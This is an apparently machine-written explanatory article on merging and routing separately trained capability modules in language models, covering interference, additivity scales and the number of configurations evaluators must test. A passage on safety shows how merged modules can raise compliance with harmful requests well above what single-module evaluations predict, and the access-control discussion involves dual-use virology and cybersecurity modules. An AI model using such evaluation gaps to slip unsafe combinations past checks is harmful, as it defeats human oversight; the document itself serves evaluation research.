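# Combining separately trained AI capability modules: interference, new behaviour and how many configurations to test

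## What capability modules are and how they are combined

A capability module is a separately trained set of weights that adds one capability to a language model, such as writing database queries or answering questions in virology. A developer can add the module to the model and remove it later. Modules can be small add-on matrices, differences between the weights of two versions of a model, or whole blocks inside the network with an on/off switch. Modules built for the same underlying model can run together. People who evaluate a model's capabilities and safety before release will often have test results for each module alone, but it is an open question whether those results still hold when several modules are active at once.

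### Weights and weight changes

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Most of them are arranged in large rectangular arrays called weight matrices. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes from an input, so they vary with the input. In a typical layer, the network multiplies a list of activations by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and passes the new list to the next layer.

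Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model, called the base model, on a narrower set of examples. The base model can already be a fully trained chat model. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, for example, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) added modules for maths, code, tool use and safety to one with 7 billion parameters.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones leaves a list of changes, one number per weight. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named this list the task vector and showed that it can be used in arithmetic. Adding the whole task vector to the base model gives back the fine-tuned model. Adding half of it gives a model partway between the two, and subtracting it pushes the base model away from what the fine-tuned model learned. In one experiment,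 they fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of its outputs that a classifier marked as toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%.

A task vector is as large as the model itself, which makes a collection of them expensive to store. A smaller kind of module came a year and a half earlier. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA* (short for low-rank adaptation), froze the base model's weight matrix W₀ and trained only a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is a small number. The adapted matrix is

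W = W₀ + BA.

A square matrix with 12,288 rows, a size found in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while a rank-4 adapter for it holds 98,304. B starts as all zeros, so the adapter changes nothing at first. The product BA has the same shape as W₀, so it is a weight change like a task vector, but limited to the matrices the adapter modifies. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026) describe LoRA as the standard approach to fine-tuning large models, with adapters that are often 1–2% of the model's size.

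### Adding weight changes into one model

The simplest way to combine modules is to add their weight changes to the base model, which produces a merge: one model, the same size as the base, that runs at the same speed. Each change gets a mixing weight, written λ, the number by which the developer multiplies it before adding:

W = W₀ + λ₁ΔW₁ + λ₂ΔW₂ + …

Here is the sum for two rank-1 adapters applied to a 2×2 matrix. For module 1, B is the column (1, 0) and A is the row (0.5, 1). For module 2, B is the column (1, 2) and A is the row (−1, 0).

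| Matrix | First row | Second row | Output for the input (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base matrix W₀ | 2, 1 | 0, 3 | (3, 3) |
| Change from module 1 | 0.5, 1 | 0, 0 | (1.5, 0) |
| Change from module 2 | −1, 0 | −2, 0 | (−1, −2) |
| Merge, both mixing weights 1 | 1.5, 2 | −2, 3 | (3.5, 1) |
| Merge, both mixing weights 0.5 | 1.75, 1.5 | −1, 3 | (3.25, 2) |

In the top left entry, one module adds 0.5 and the other subtracts 1, so the merge keeps only the net change of −0.5. The outputs add exactly: (3, 3) + (1.5, 0) + (−1, −2) = (3.5, 1). This holds for a single matrix with a fixed input. A real model has many layers with nonlinear functions between them, and a change in an early layer alters the input to every later one, so adding the weights exactly does not guarantee that the modules' effects on the model's behaviour will add.

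AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters*, the documentation of a software library for adapters, lists more than one way to merge LoRA modules. By default, the library adds the B matrices together and the A matrices together, and only then multiplies the two sums. In the example, with both mixing weights at 1, the product is the column (2, 2) times the row (−0.5, 1), and the merged matrix has rows (1, 3) and (−1, 5). Its output for the same input is (4, 4) instead of (3.5, 1). The difference comes from cross terms, module 1's B multiplied by module 2's A and the reverse, which neither module contained when its developer trained and tested it. Two people who report merging the same adapters at the same mixing weights may therefore be describing different models.

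Merging also depends on a common starting point, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains why. Reordering the units inside a layer, and rearranging the neighbouring matrices to match, doesn't change what the network computes. Two networks trained from scratch end up with unrelated orderings, so averaging them entry by entry mixes features that don't correspond. Modules fine-tuned from one base model keep its ordering, so an entry in one module's weight change corresponds to the same entry in another's.

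Choosing the mixing weights is mostly trial and error. Some methods use a single λ for all modules, as in the formula that *Rethinking Expert Training for Model Merging with Prompt Learning* (2026) starts from. Others give each module its own. For example, Hugging Face's guide *Model merging* combines an instruction-following adapter, an advertising-copy adapter and a database-query adapter at weights of 2, 1 and 1 under one method, and at 2, 0.3 and 0.7 under another. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of models trained in stages to act as agents, found that merged performance was very uneven across mixing weights because each capability responds differently to the size of its task vector.

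### Summing outputs, and routing

A developer can instead leave the modules as separate blocks and add up what they compute. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, place several small blocks beside the main block in each layer (they train all of them in one run, steering each kind of data towards its own block). The layer's output is

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in),

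where h_in is the list of activations entering the layer, E₁ is the main block, the other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 for on or 0 for off. The main block is always on. Setting a module's m to 0 removes it and leaves every other weight as it was.

For LoRA adapters, merging weights and summing outputs are mathematically equivalent, since (W₀ + BA)x equals W₀x + BAx for any input x. Operators of the shared services that *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes use this equivalence to run requests from many customers together through one copy of the base model, adding the output of each request's own adapter. The blocks that Roland and colleagues use contain a nonlinear function, so no single matrix reproduces the sum of their outputs.

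Output summing can also happen at the end of the network. *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues, 2026) compares merging with ensembling, which runs each adapted model separately and takes a weighted average of their next-token probabilities. Ensembling N modules requires N full runs of the model.

Routing makes the combination depend on the input. Lotfi and colleagues define it as merging with input-dependent mixing weights, so a maths question and a legal question pass through different blends of the same library. In *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), the modules are whole blocks ("experts") that different data owners can train without sharing their data with one another. At each layer, a router (a small additional matrix) scores every expert using the current token's activations. The layer runs only the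 k highest-scoring experts and adds their outputs, weighted by those scores. Other routers work on whole queries and pick from LoRA adapters. *JevSoup* (2026) pairs each adapter with a short written description of its abilities and builds a new weight change for each input from the relevant adapters. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) runs its router over a pool of more than 1,500 adapters.

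Actual systems mix these methods. Morrison and colleagues route tokens among separately trained blocks. Reinforcement learning had also changed the attention layers that all the blocks share, so the researchers merge those layers by averaging them.

### Why developers combine modules

The oldest reason for using separate modules is that they save storage and training. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred fully fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 would take up about 35 terabytes, while one copy with a hundred adapters takes about 354 gigabytes. Modules also reduce training when capabilities are added over time. If each new capability means retraining on the data for all the earlier ones, four additions take 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units of training, and the total grows with the square of the number of capabilities. Separate modules take four units, plus whatever is needed to join them. Morrison and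 colleagues found that 5% of the fine-tuning data was enough to train the router that joins their modules.

Combining modules also lets people reuse existing models. Ilharco and colleagues searched a public repository for fine-tuned models compatible with theirs and found 427 whose task vectors they could try adding, without access to anyone's training data. Because combining models doesn't require that access, teams within a company can also work separately. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model from Cohere, describes separate teams training expert models in code, safety, many languages and other areas, each with its own data and settings, before Cohere merged them into the released model.

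The third reason, giving different users different capabilities, bears most directly on safety. Dual-use knowledge may help one person make a vaccine and another make a pathogen. Roland and colleagues propose serving a virology module only to users with a legitimate need. They point out that training a separate model on suitably filtered data for each kind of user would be the cleanest alternative, but is too expensive at the scale of leading models. Shi and colleagues also consider data rights. A licence may forbid commercial use of some text, or a company may want only engineers with access to its internal code to get coding suggestions that draw on it. A module trained on toxic writing might be useful to researchers building a toxicity filter but unwelcome in a public chatbot.

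A developer who merges modules for cost or convenience usually ends up with one model and can test it. A developer who uses modules for access control deploys many combinations at once, some of which may go to only a handful of users.

### Configurations

A configuration is a choice of which modules are active and what mixing weights they have, given a fixed method of combining them. When a router sets the mixing weights for each token, the developer chooses only which modules the router can use, and that choice is the configuration.

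If every module is simply on or off, each one doubles the number of configurations, and n modules give 2ⁿ. Roland and colleagues built a model with four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Four modules give sixteen configurations:

| Modules switched on | Configurations |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One | 4 |
| Two | 6 |
| Three | 4 |
| All four | 1 |

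Testing the base model and then each module alone covers five of the sixteen configurations. The other eleven, such as virology together with cybersecurity, contain at least two modules, so single-module tests don't cover them. Mixing weights add more configurations. Even three settings per module (off, half strength and full strength) raise the count from sixteen to 81. Ilharco and colleagues tested every subset of eight task vectors, but they were working with image classifiers, which can be tested by counting correct labels. A safety evaluation of a language model takes far more work. Cohere's engineers, who summed up their experience in the heading "Merging is cheap, evaluation is expensive", tracked 500 separate metrics for Command A.

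If an evaluator can predict how a combination behaves from separate tests of its parts, five tests can replace sixteen. Cohere's experience is mixed evidence for this. Its engineers set the mixing weights by hand and found that raising an expert's weight usually improved the model in that expert's field, as one would expect. The weights had to sum to one, so raising one expert's weight lowered others, and the resulting losses in other fields were "much less predictable". The engineers began building merges with one expert left out to find cases where an expert was damaging the rest. Small differences in style or formatting between the experts' training data were enough to cause some of these conflicts.

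## What it means for a combination to be predictable

The simplest forecast for a combination is that its modules' effects add up. If a maths module raises some measurement by 5 points and a code module raises it by 3, the model with both should be 8 points above the base model. Write f(none) for the measurement on the base model, f(A) and f(B) for the model with one module, and f(AB) for the model with both. The combination is additive if

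f(AB) − f(none) = [f(A) − f(none)] + [f(B) − f(none)].

The equation means nothing until someone chooses what f measures, and whether a merge is additive can depend on that choice.

### Additive on which scale

If f is the list of weights, every plain merge is additive because the developer made it by adding weight changes, but users see only behaviour. Logits, the scores a network gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities, are the scale closest to behaviour on which addition still makes sense. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) add each token's logits under modules A and B, then subtract its logit under the base model. This is equivalent to multiplying the two modules' probabilities for the token, dividing by the base model's, and rescaling so that the probabilities of all tokens sum to 1. Additive logits are therefore also additive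 log-probabilities, apart from one constant per prompt from the rescaling. They call this "a chosen operationalization of additivity", and other choices are possible.

Benchmark scores may not be additive even when the logits are. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the lead is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. If each module alone adds 2 to the lead and merging both adds 4, the logits are exactly additive. The last column gives f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(none), which is zero for an additive combination.

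| Measurement | Base | A alone | B alone | Both | Departure from additivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question, lead | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Easy question, probability of right answer | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |
| Hard question, lead | −4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard question, probability of right answer | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.50 | +0.28 |

The modules have the same effect on the logits in both questions, but they look redundant on the easy one, because a probability can't go above 1, and look as if they reinforce each other on the hard one. A benchmark that marks each answer right or wrong exaggerates this difference. With slightly stronger modules, the merged model would get the hard question right while each module alone still got it wrong.

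Statisticians who test two treatments at once have the same problem. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the formula in the last column for response rates, alongside versions that use ratios of rates and ratios of odds. For the hard question, the formula in the last column, which uses differences, gives a positive interaction. The ratio of rates is about 0.6, which is a negative interaction because 1 would mean none. The ratio of odds is exactly 1, so on that measure there is no interaction.

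Geneticists have measured how often an apparent interaction depends on the scale. In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) examined whether genetic scores for 32 traits have different effects in men and women. They found 188 significant interactions. Taking logarithms removed 23% of them, and 46% disappeared on at least one power or logarithmic scale. In their clearest example, height, a variant that makes people 1% taller adds more centimetres to men, who are taller on average, so it interacts with sex on the centimetre scale but not on the logarithmic scale.

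Interactions in which an effect changes sign remain under every rescaling that keeps the order of the values. If module A raises a score alone but lowers it when module B is present, no such rescaling will make their effects additive. An evaluator can therefore check for sign changes without first deciding which scale is right.

### Interactions among two, three or more modules

The quantity in the table's last column is the two-module interaction:

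I(A,B) = f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(none).

Jaeger, Fitzgerald and Harms (2026), in *Epistasis*, a review of how mutations combine in proteins, treat it as a residual, the observed value minus the additive prediction. Rearranged, it is also the amount by which A's effect changes when B is switched on. This second reading extends to three modules: measure the interaction of A and B with C on, then subtract their interaction with C off. Written out, that is

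I(A,B,C) = f(ABC) − f(AB) − f(AC) − f(BC) + f(A) + f(B) + f(C) − f(none).

The signs follow the inclusion-exclusion rule. Subtracting the three pairs removes each module's own effect twice, so the formula adds the single modules back and then corrects for the base model. In an example from Jaeger and colleagues, two mutations have an interaction of 1.3 without a third mutation and 2.2 with it, so the three-way interaction is the difference, 0.9. Larger groups work the same way. *Learning the pattern of epistasis linking genotype and phenotype in a protein* defines an interaction among n mutations as the degree to which an interaction among n − 1 of them depends on the remaining one.

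The interaction order is the smallest number of modules that must be combined for an interaction to appear. It is two if some pair isn't additive, and three if every pair is additive but some trio isn't.

Mixing scales in one formula can give an interaction the wrong sign. Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025), in *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*, studied a common genetics formula that predicts by multiplying effects but measures the error by subtracting. It always gets the sign right for pairs. For triples with randomly drawn values, it disagreed about 28% of the time with a formula that uses one scale throughout. When they reanalysed 7,957 published three-gene interactions in yeast, 12% changed sign.

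The size of an effect also depends on the starting point. *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* describes a change to a protein-binding molecule that shifts the binding energy by 2.22 kilocalories per mole with the original protein and by −1.54 when the protein carries a certain mutation. The effect is large when measured from the original protein but close to zero when averaged over versions of the protein. The formulas above measure the effects of capability modules from the base model, which suits an evaluator who has tested each module alone.

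A set of n modules has 2ⁿ interaction terms, including the base value and the single effects, which is also the number of on/off configurations. The full list of terms therefore contains the same information as the full set of test results. Finding every term requires testing every configuration, unless the evaluator has a reason to treat some of them as zero.

### A neuron with a threshold

A single artificial neuron can produce interactions of any order. Suppose the neuron outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and 0 for any smaller input. The base model supplies an input of 0, and each module adds a fixed amount.

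| | Each module adds 0.6 | Each module adds 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Output with one module | 0 | 0 |
| Output with two modules | 0.2 | 0 |
| Output with three modules | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Two-module interaction | 0.2 | 0 |
| Three-module interaction | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Two modules that each add 0.6 to the neuron's input have no effect alone, because the neuron's threshold is 1. Together they supply 1.2, and the neuron outputs 0.2. Testing every pair would reveal this interaction but would not predict the output of three such modules, because three pairs at 0.2 each suggest 0.6 and the actual output is 0.8. Interactions among modules that add 0.4 each are harder to detect, because a pair supplies only 0.8 and the neuron outputs nothing until all three are on, when it outputs 0.2. The interaction order can be as high as the number of modules. For example, if ten modules add 0.11 each, any nine supply 0.99,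 so the neuron outputs nothing unless all ten are on.

The neuron's inputs are additive. Only its output shows an interaction, and anyone who knows the threshold and the three inputs can predict that output exactly. Jaeger and colleagues argue from a similar example, a hypothetical protein that switches on a gene. Each mutation changes the protein's sensitivity and its maximum output, and these changes combine by simple rules, yet the measured activity shows a three-way interaction. They conclude that an interaction is a sign that the additive model is wrong and that researchers should replace it with a model of the mechanism. Such a model also gains parameters more slowly as mutations are added. With four mutations, theirs has 10 parameters, while a full list of interactions has 16.

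Relying on this for language models has two difficulties. First, an evaluator who sees only the neuron's output records 0 for every module alone, whether that module adds 0.1 or 0.9, and so cannot use even the correct rule without access to the inputs. Second, a better scale may not remove every interaction. Sailer and Harms (2017), in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, reanalysed seven experimental datasets with reported interactions among three or more mutations. Five of the datasets had a nonlinear scale. After correcting for it, Sailer and Harms still found such interactions in all seven.

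### Weight disentanglement

*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) defines weight disentanglement, a stricter property than additivity. It assumes that each task has its own set of inputs, with no overlap between tasks. A model is weight disentangled if each task vector changes the model's outputs only on that task's inputs. On an input from task A, the merged model gives the same output as the model with only A's task vector added, at the same mixing weight. On an input that belongs to none of the tasks, it gives the base model's output.

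This avoids the problem of scale. On an input from task A, f(AB) equals f(A) and f(B) equals f(none), so the four terms of the interaction cancel no matter what f measures.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured how close real models come to this by computing a disentanglement error for pairs of tasks. The error is the share of task A's test inputs on which the merged model and module A alone give different predictions, plus the corresponding share for task B. They worked mainly with CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text. The error was small near the base model and grew once both mixing weights exceeded 1, and the region of low error was wider in larger models. Disentanglement seems to come from the base model's original training. When they fine-tuned the smallest model from random weights, it averaged 48.5% accuracy on single tasks, but adding the task vectors gave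 5.5%, about the same as before any training.

*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) argues that disentanglement describes the desired result but doesn't explain what causes it. The paper proves that a certain property of the model is sufficient for disentanglement and also makes weight vectors orthogonal (at right angles to one another). Developers can't impose this property directly, so the paper's method trains for orthogonality instead.

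The assumption of separate inputs is a bigger limitation for capability modules than for image tasks. Image tasks separate easily because a photo of a traffic sign is not a handwritten digit. But a request for a program that solves a maths problem falls under both a code module and a maths module, so the definition gives no prediction for it. Many requests that would worry an evaluator, such as one that needs two kinds of dangerous expertise, also fall under more than one module.

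### What linearised models gain and give up

One way to get closer to disentanglement is to replace the network with a straight-line approximation around the base weights W₀:

f_lin(x; W₀ + τ) = f(x; W₀) + J(x)τ.

Here x is the input, τ is a task vector, and J(x) holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, which measure how fast each output changes as each weight moves away from its base value. Linearised fine-tuning trains this approximation instead of the original network. With two modules the output is f(x; W₀) + J(x)τ_A + J(x)τ_B, which is exactly additive, so interactions of every order are zero. This additivity comes from leaving some behaviour out. For example, the threshold neuron's output is flat around an input of 0, so a linear approximation made there never fires, however many modules add to its input.

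Additivity doesn't guarantee disentanglement, because J(x)τ_B may not be zero on task A's inputs. In *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026) show that in a linearised model this term accounts for all of the disturbance that B causes in task A's activations. They add a training penalty to keep it small, but linearised models do fairly well even without the penalty. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest this is partly because the patterns that a linearised CLIP model uses to learn a task are strongest on that task's own images. When they trained a model on aerial photographs, the patterns it used were much weaker on pictures of cars.

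In their tests, merging eight ordinary fine-tuned versions of the smallest CLIP model gave an average accuracy of 71.4%, and merging eight linearised ones gave 76.5%. *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap when every mixing weight is left at 1. The ordinary merge fell to 32.0%, below the base model's 48.4%, while the linearised merge reached 77.4%. Tuning the mixing weight raised the ordinary merge to 73.5%.

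Linearised models are less accurate on single tasks. In *Watch Where You Linearize*, Hidekel and Raviv (2026) report that they averaged 87.5% on six image tasks, against 93.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues estimate that a linearised model also takes two or three times as long to run. Merging linearised models can also give a worse result than merging ordinary ones. On six language tasks, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, Sommariva and colleagues' ordinary merge scored 78.2% at its best mixing weight, while their merge of plain linearised models scored 76.4% at its best weight. Linearised models beat the ordinary merge only when their training included a penalty on interference, which raised the score to as much as 82.5%.

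They then trained an ordinary network to imitate a linearised one, with a penalty on changes that would affect other kinds of input. Its eight-task merge reached 88.3% accuracy, which is 98.3% of the single-task accuracy. It needed no extra compute to run, though training took three times as long. The penalty alone came closer to this result than the imitation alone, so keeping each module's effects local seems to matter more for a good merge than making them strictly additive.

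### Four claims that are often run together

Calling a combination predictable may mean that it is additive, that it keeps each module's skill, that some other rule can forecast it, or that it is safe. A combination can meet any one of these criteria and fail another.

An additive combination can lose skills. Suppose the base model is undecided on a maths question, a maths module puts the right answer ahead by 2 logits, and a style module puts it behind by 3. An additive merge puts the right answer behind by 1, so the model gets the question wrong. In practice, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' linearised merges had exactly additive outputs but kept only 85% of their single-task accuracy.

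A combination can also keep every skill without being additive. On the easy question in the first table, the merge does better than either module alone, but its gain in probability is smaller than the sum of their separate gains. The threshold neuron is more worrying because its new output could appear while each module's own benchmark score stays the same. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues point out that even full disentanglement does not guarantee skill. If a module performs badly at some mixing weight, a disentangled merge reproduces the bad performance.

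A combination can be predictable even if the modules' effects are not additive or their skills do not stay intact. Hidekel and Raviv use derivatives to forecast how much accuracy an ordinary fine-tuned model will lose when another task vector is added to it. Zhu and colleagues measure interaction as a share of the merged model's total shift from the base model. They predicted which new pairs of modules would interact more strongly and were right in all eight comparisons.

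Safety is a separate matter, because a merge that keeps a dangerous skill intact has worked as designed. Zhu and colleagues call their measurements "diagnostics, not safety guarantees", and note that including a safety-trained adapter doesn't establish how the merged model will respond to harmful requests. The hard question in the first table shows how an additive merge can break a safety limit. If its probabilities are the chance that a model complies with a harmful request, and the limit is 25%, each module passes on its own at 12%. An evaluator who adds the increases in percentage points would expect 22% from the pair and pass it too, but the merged model, whose logits are exactly additive, complies half the time.

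## How modules interfere with one another

Because modules are trained separately, their weight changes are not adjusted to work together. When a developer adds the changes together, they can cancel within a single weight, accumulate in a shared direction, affect inputs meant for another module, or alter the activations that a later layer receives. LoRA adapters can also interfere when software merges their thin matrices before multiplying them. Most remedies address only one or two of these problems.

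### Opposite signs

Suppose three modules change the same four weights, with the changes given in thousandths.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module A | 5 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| Module B | −3 | 6 | 1 | −1 |
| Module C | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Plain average | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| TIES, keeping each module's two largest changes | 4.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

For weight 1, averaging gives modules A and C half of their change or less, and moves the weight in the wrong direction for B. In the other columns, the changes shrink even though the modules hardly conflict. For example, only module B makes a large change to weight 2, and averaging it with the two small changes from A and C cuts it from 6 to 2.

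TIES, a merging method from 2023, treats both problems in three steps:

1. Trim: in each module, keep only the largest changes (often the top 20%) and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign: for each weight, total the surviving positive changes and the surviving negative ones, and choose the sign with the larger total.
3. Average: for each weight, average only the surviving changes that have the chosen sign, then multiply by the mixing weight.

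When modules change a weight in opposite directions, TIES averages only the changes in the direction with the larger total. In weight 1, the positive changes total 9 and the negative ones 3, so TIES averages 5 and 4. Module B's change was −3, but the merged change is +4.5, which is further from −3 than the plain average was.

DARE, also from 2023, sets a random share p of each module's changes to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1−p). With p at 0.5, the changes (4, 4, 4, 4) might become (8, 0, 0, 8). The rationale is that fine-tuning changes are highly redundant, so thinned modules should less often change the same weight. With p at 0.9, two modules both keep their changes to a given weight only 1% of the time. But the surviving changes are ten times larger, so the sum of the thinned modules, averaged over the random draws, exactly equals the sum of the original modules. A layer's output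 adds contributions from thousands of weights, which averages out much of the randomness, so there is little reason to expect DARE to remove systematic interference.

*Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, R and P, 2026) tested both methods by merging four versions of a 421-million-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions. Each version was trained for one extra skill, such as ignoring instructions planted in the text. Retention in the table is the share of a module's standalone gain that remains after merging, averaged over the four skills.

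| Merge of four modules | Retention | Change in general accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, mixing weight 0.25 (the average) | 52% | +1.7 |
| Plain sum, mixing weight 0.5 | 75% | +1.1 |
| Plain sum, mixing weight 1 | 42% | −9.0 |
| Trimming without sign election | 31% | +0.5 |
| Sign election without trimming | 59% | +1.9 |
| TIES, mixing weight 1 | 64% | +1.5 |
| TIES, mixing weight 1.5 | 76% | +1.1 |
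| DARE, p = 0.9, mixing weight 1 | 38% | −9.5 |

Sign election helped more than trimming, and DARE did not repair the damage done by the full sum. The mixing weight also mattered a lot. A plain sum at 0.5 did about as well as the best version of TIES, although both figures are somewhat inflated because the best settings were chosen using the test questions. Training one model on all the data gave retention of 116–120%, well above any merge. Retention can exceed 100% because each skill also benefits from the other skills' data.

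Counts of sign conflicts can be a misleading measure of interference when modules share training noise. Among weights that two modules both changed strongly, Khan and colleagues found opposite signs about 12% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated changes. This low rate is weak evidence that the modules cooperate, because the researchers computed every module's changes by subtracting the same reference model, so all the modules share that model's random training noise. Over all the weights that both modules changed, signs agreed 66.5% of the time, and the shared noise alone would produce about 65%. From repeated training runs, they estimate that only about 3% of a module's squared length belongs to the skill. Most of the conflicts that TIES resolves in this model are therefore probably conflicts between noise.

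### Shared directions that add up too far

Modules can also cause damage when they make the same change. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into simple pieces. Each piece responds to one direction in the input (a particular pattern of activations), produces one direction in the output, and has a strength called its singular value. Suppose three modules each strengthen the same direction by 2, perhaps because all three learned to give short answers, and each also strengthens by 1 a direction that the others don't change.

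| | Shared direction | Each private direction |
|---|---|---|
| One module alone | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of the three | 6 | 1 |
| Average of the three | 2 | 0.33 |
| Singular value calibration | 2 | 1 |
| Iso-C | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Summing the three modules triples the direction they share. Averaging them corrects this but cuts every direction used by only one module to a third, so no single mixing weight keeps both shared and private directions at their original strength.

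Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Knowledge Hurts*, measure the excess separately for each output direction. If aᵢ is the list of numbers describing how module i's weight change feeds that direction, the merge scales module i's contribution by

sᵢ = 1 + Σ (aⱼ · aᵢ)/(aᵢ · aᵢ),

where the sum runs over the other modules j. In the shared direction, the three lists are identical, so s is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Their remedy, singular value calibration, takes the SVD of the merged change, computes s for every module in every output direction, and divides each singular value by the average s. A floor replaces very small values of s. With the floor at 1, the method can only shrink directions, which gives the result in the table.

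On eight image tasks with the smallest CLIP model, calibration raised the accuracy of a plain merge from 68.9% to 81.9% and that of a TIES merge from 72.6% to 80.0%. TIES resolves sign conflicts, so resolving them had left much of the over-amplification in place. These runs used a lower floor, which also lets the method strengthen weak directions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, calibration raised the score of a merge of 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models from 46.1 to 52.2.

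The overlap seems to be mainly on the output side. *Crowded in B-Space* (Tang and Yang, 2026) found that adapters for different tasks repeatedly use a small set of output directions in their B matrices, while their A matrices are much more specific to each task. This fits a check by Li, Peng and colleagues, in which calibrating by the overlap between input directions instead lowered the plain merge's score to 64.9%.

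Other SVD methods change the directions themselves. *Task Singular Vectors* (2025) measures interference by how far the modules' singular directions overlap, and introduces a method called TSV-Merge to reduce it. For T modules, the method works on one layer at a time:

1. Take the SVD of each module's change and keep the strongest 1/T of its pieces.
2. Collect the output directions from all modules and shift them as little as possible until they are at right angles to each other. Do the same for the input directions.
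3. Rebuild one weight change from the shifted directions and the original singular values.

Calibration adds only 0.8 points to TSV-Merge's 84.0% on the image tasks, which would make sense if TSV-Merge has already removed most of the overlap. Another recent method, Iso-C, adds the changes together and then replaces all the singular values of the sum with their average. In the example, the values 6, 1, 1 and 1 all become 2.25, which makes each private direction more than twice as strong as it was in any module.

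### Modules that respond to each other's inputs

A rank-16 adapter responds to at most 16 independent input directions in each matrix it changes, and two adapters may respond to some of the same ones. Suppose inputs from task A look like (1, 0) and inputs from task B look like (0.6, 0.8). Module A should add 1 to an output on task A inputs, and module B should subtract 1 from the same output on task B inputs. Their weight changes are the rows (1, 0) and (−0.6, −0.8), which sum to (0.4, −0.8). The merged change adds only 0.4 on a task A input and subtracts only 0.4 on a task B input, which is 40% of the intended effect, because each module also responds to the other task's inputs.

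Nothing about the two tasks makes this loss necessary. The row (1, −2) adds exactly 1 on task A's input and subtracts exactly 1 on task B's. RegMean, a method from 2022, looks for such a solution. It runs each fine-tuned model on sample inputs from its own task, records the activations Xᵢ entering a layer, and finds the merged matrix W that minimises

Σ ‖W Xᵢ − Wᵢ Xᵢ‖²,

where Wᵢ is the layer's matrix in model i. In the example, the error is zero. Real modules usually leave some error, because one matrix cannot match every model on every input. RegMean also needs sample data from each task, which TIES, DARE and the SVD methods above do not.

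### Cross-terms between LoRA factors

AdapterHub's default way of merging LoRA adapters, which adds the B matrices and the A matrices before multiplying, produces

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁.

The last two terms are the cross-terms that changed the output from (3.5, 1) to (4, 4) in the first section's worked example. Training paired A₁ with B₁, but B₂A₁ takes the input pattern that module 1 responds to and sends it to module 2's outputs. N adapters give N trained products and N(N−1) cross-terms, so ten adapters give 90.

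Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Merging LoRAs Like Playing LEGO*, isolated the problem by merging an adapter with a copy of itself. In the copy, they reordered the columns of B and the rows of A in the same way, which leaves the product BA unchanged. They then averaged the two Bs and the two As. With rank 2 and the two units swapped, the merged product is half the original product plus half the sum of the mismatched pairs, in which one unit's column of B multiplies the other unit's row of A. Average performance across seven language tasks fell from 69.7 to 65.2. One task dropped from 77.3 to 60.4, while four hardly changed or improved.

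Adding the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ avoids cross-terms. An equivalent method, which Zhao and colleagues also describe, places B₁ and B₂ side by side and stacks A₁ on top of A₂. This produces a valid adapter with exactly the summed effect, but its rank grows with every adapter added. *LoRA Merging with SVD* proposes adding the products and then using SVD to reduce the sum to a low rank.

The amount of harm cross-terms cause is less clear, because merging the factors also changes the strength of the trained products. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) shows that mixing two adapters' factors at weights λ and 1−λ scales their own products by λ² and (1−λ)². At equal weights, each adapter therefore has a quarter of its original strength instead of half. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports that merging the factors separately typically reduces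 performance by over 10%, and attributes the loss to cross-terms.

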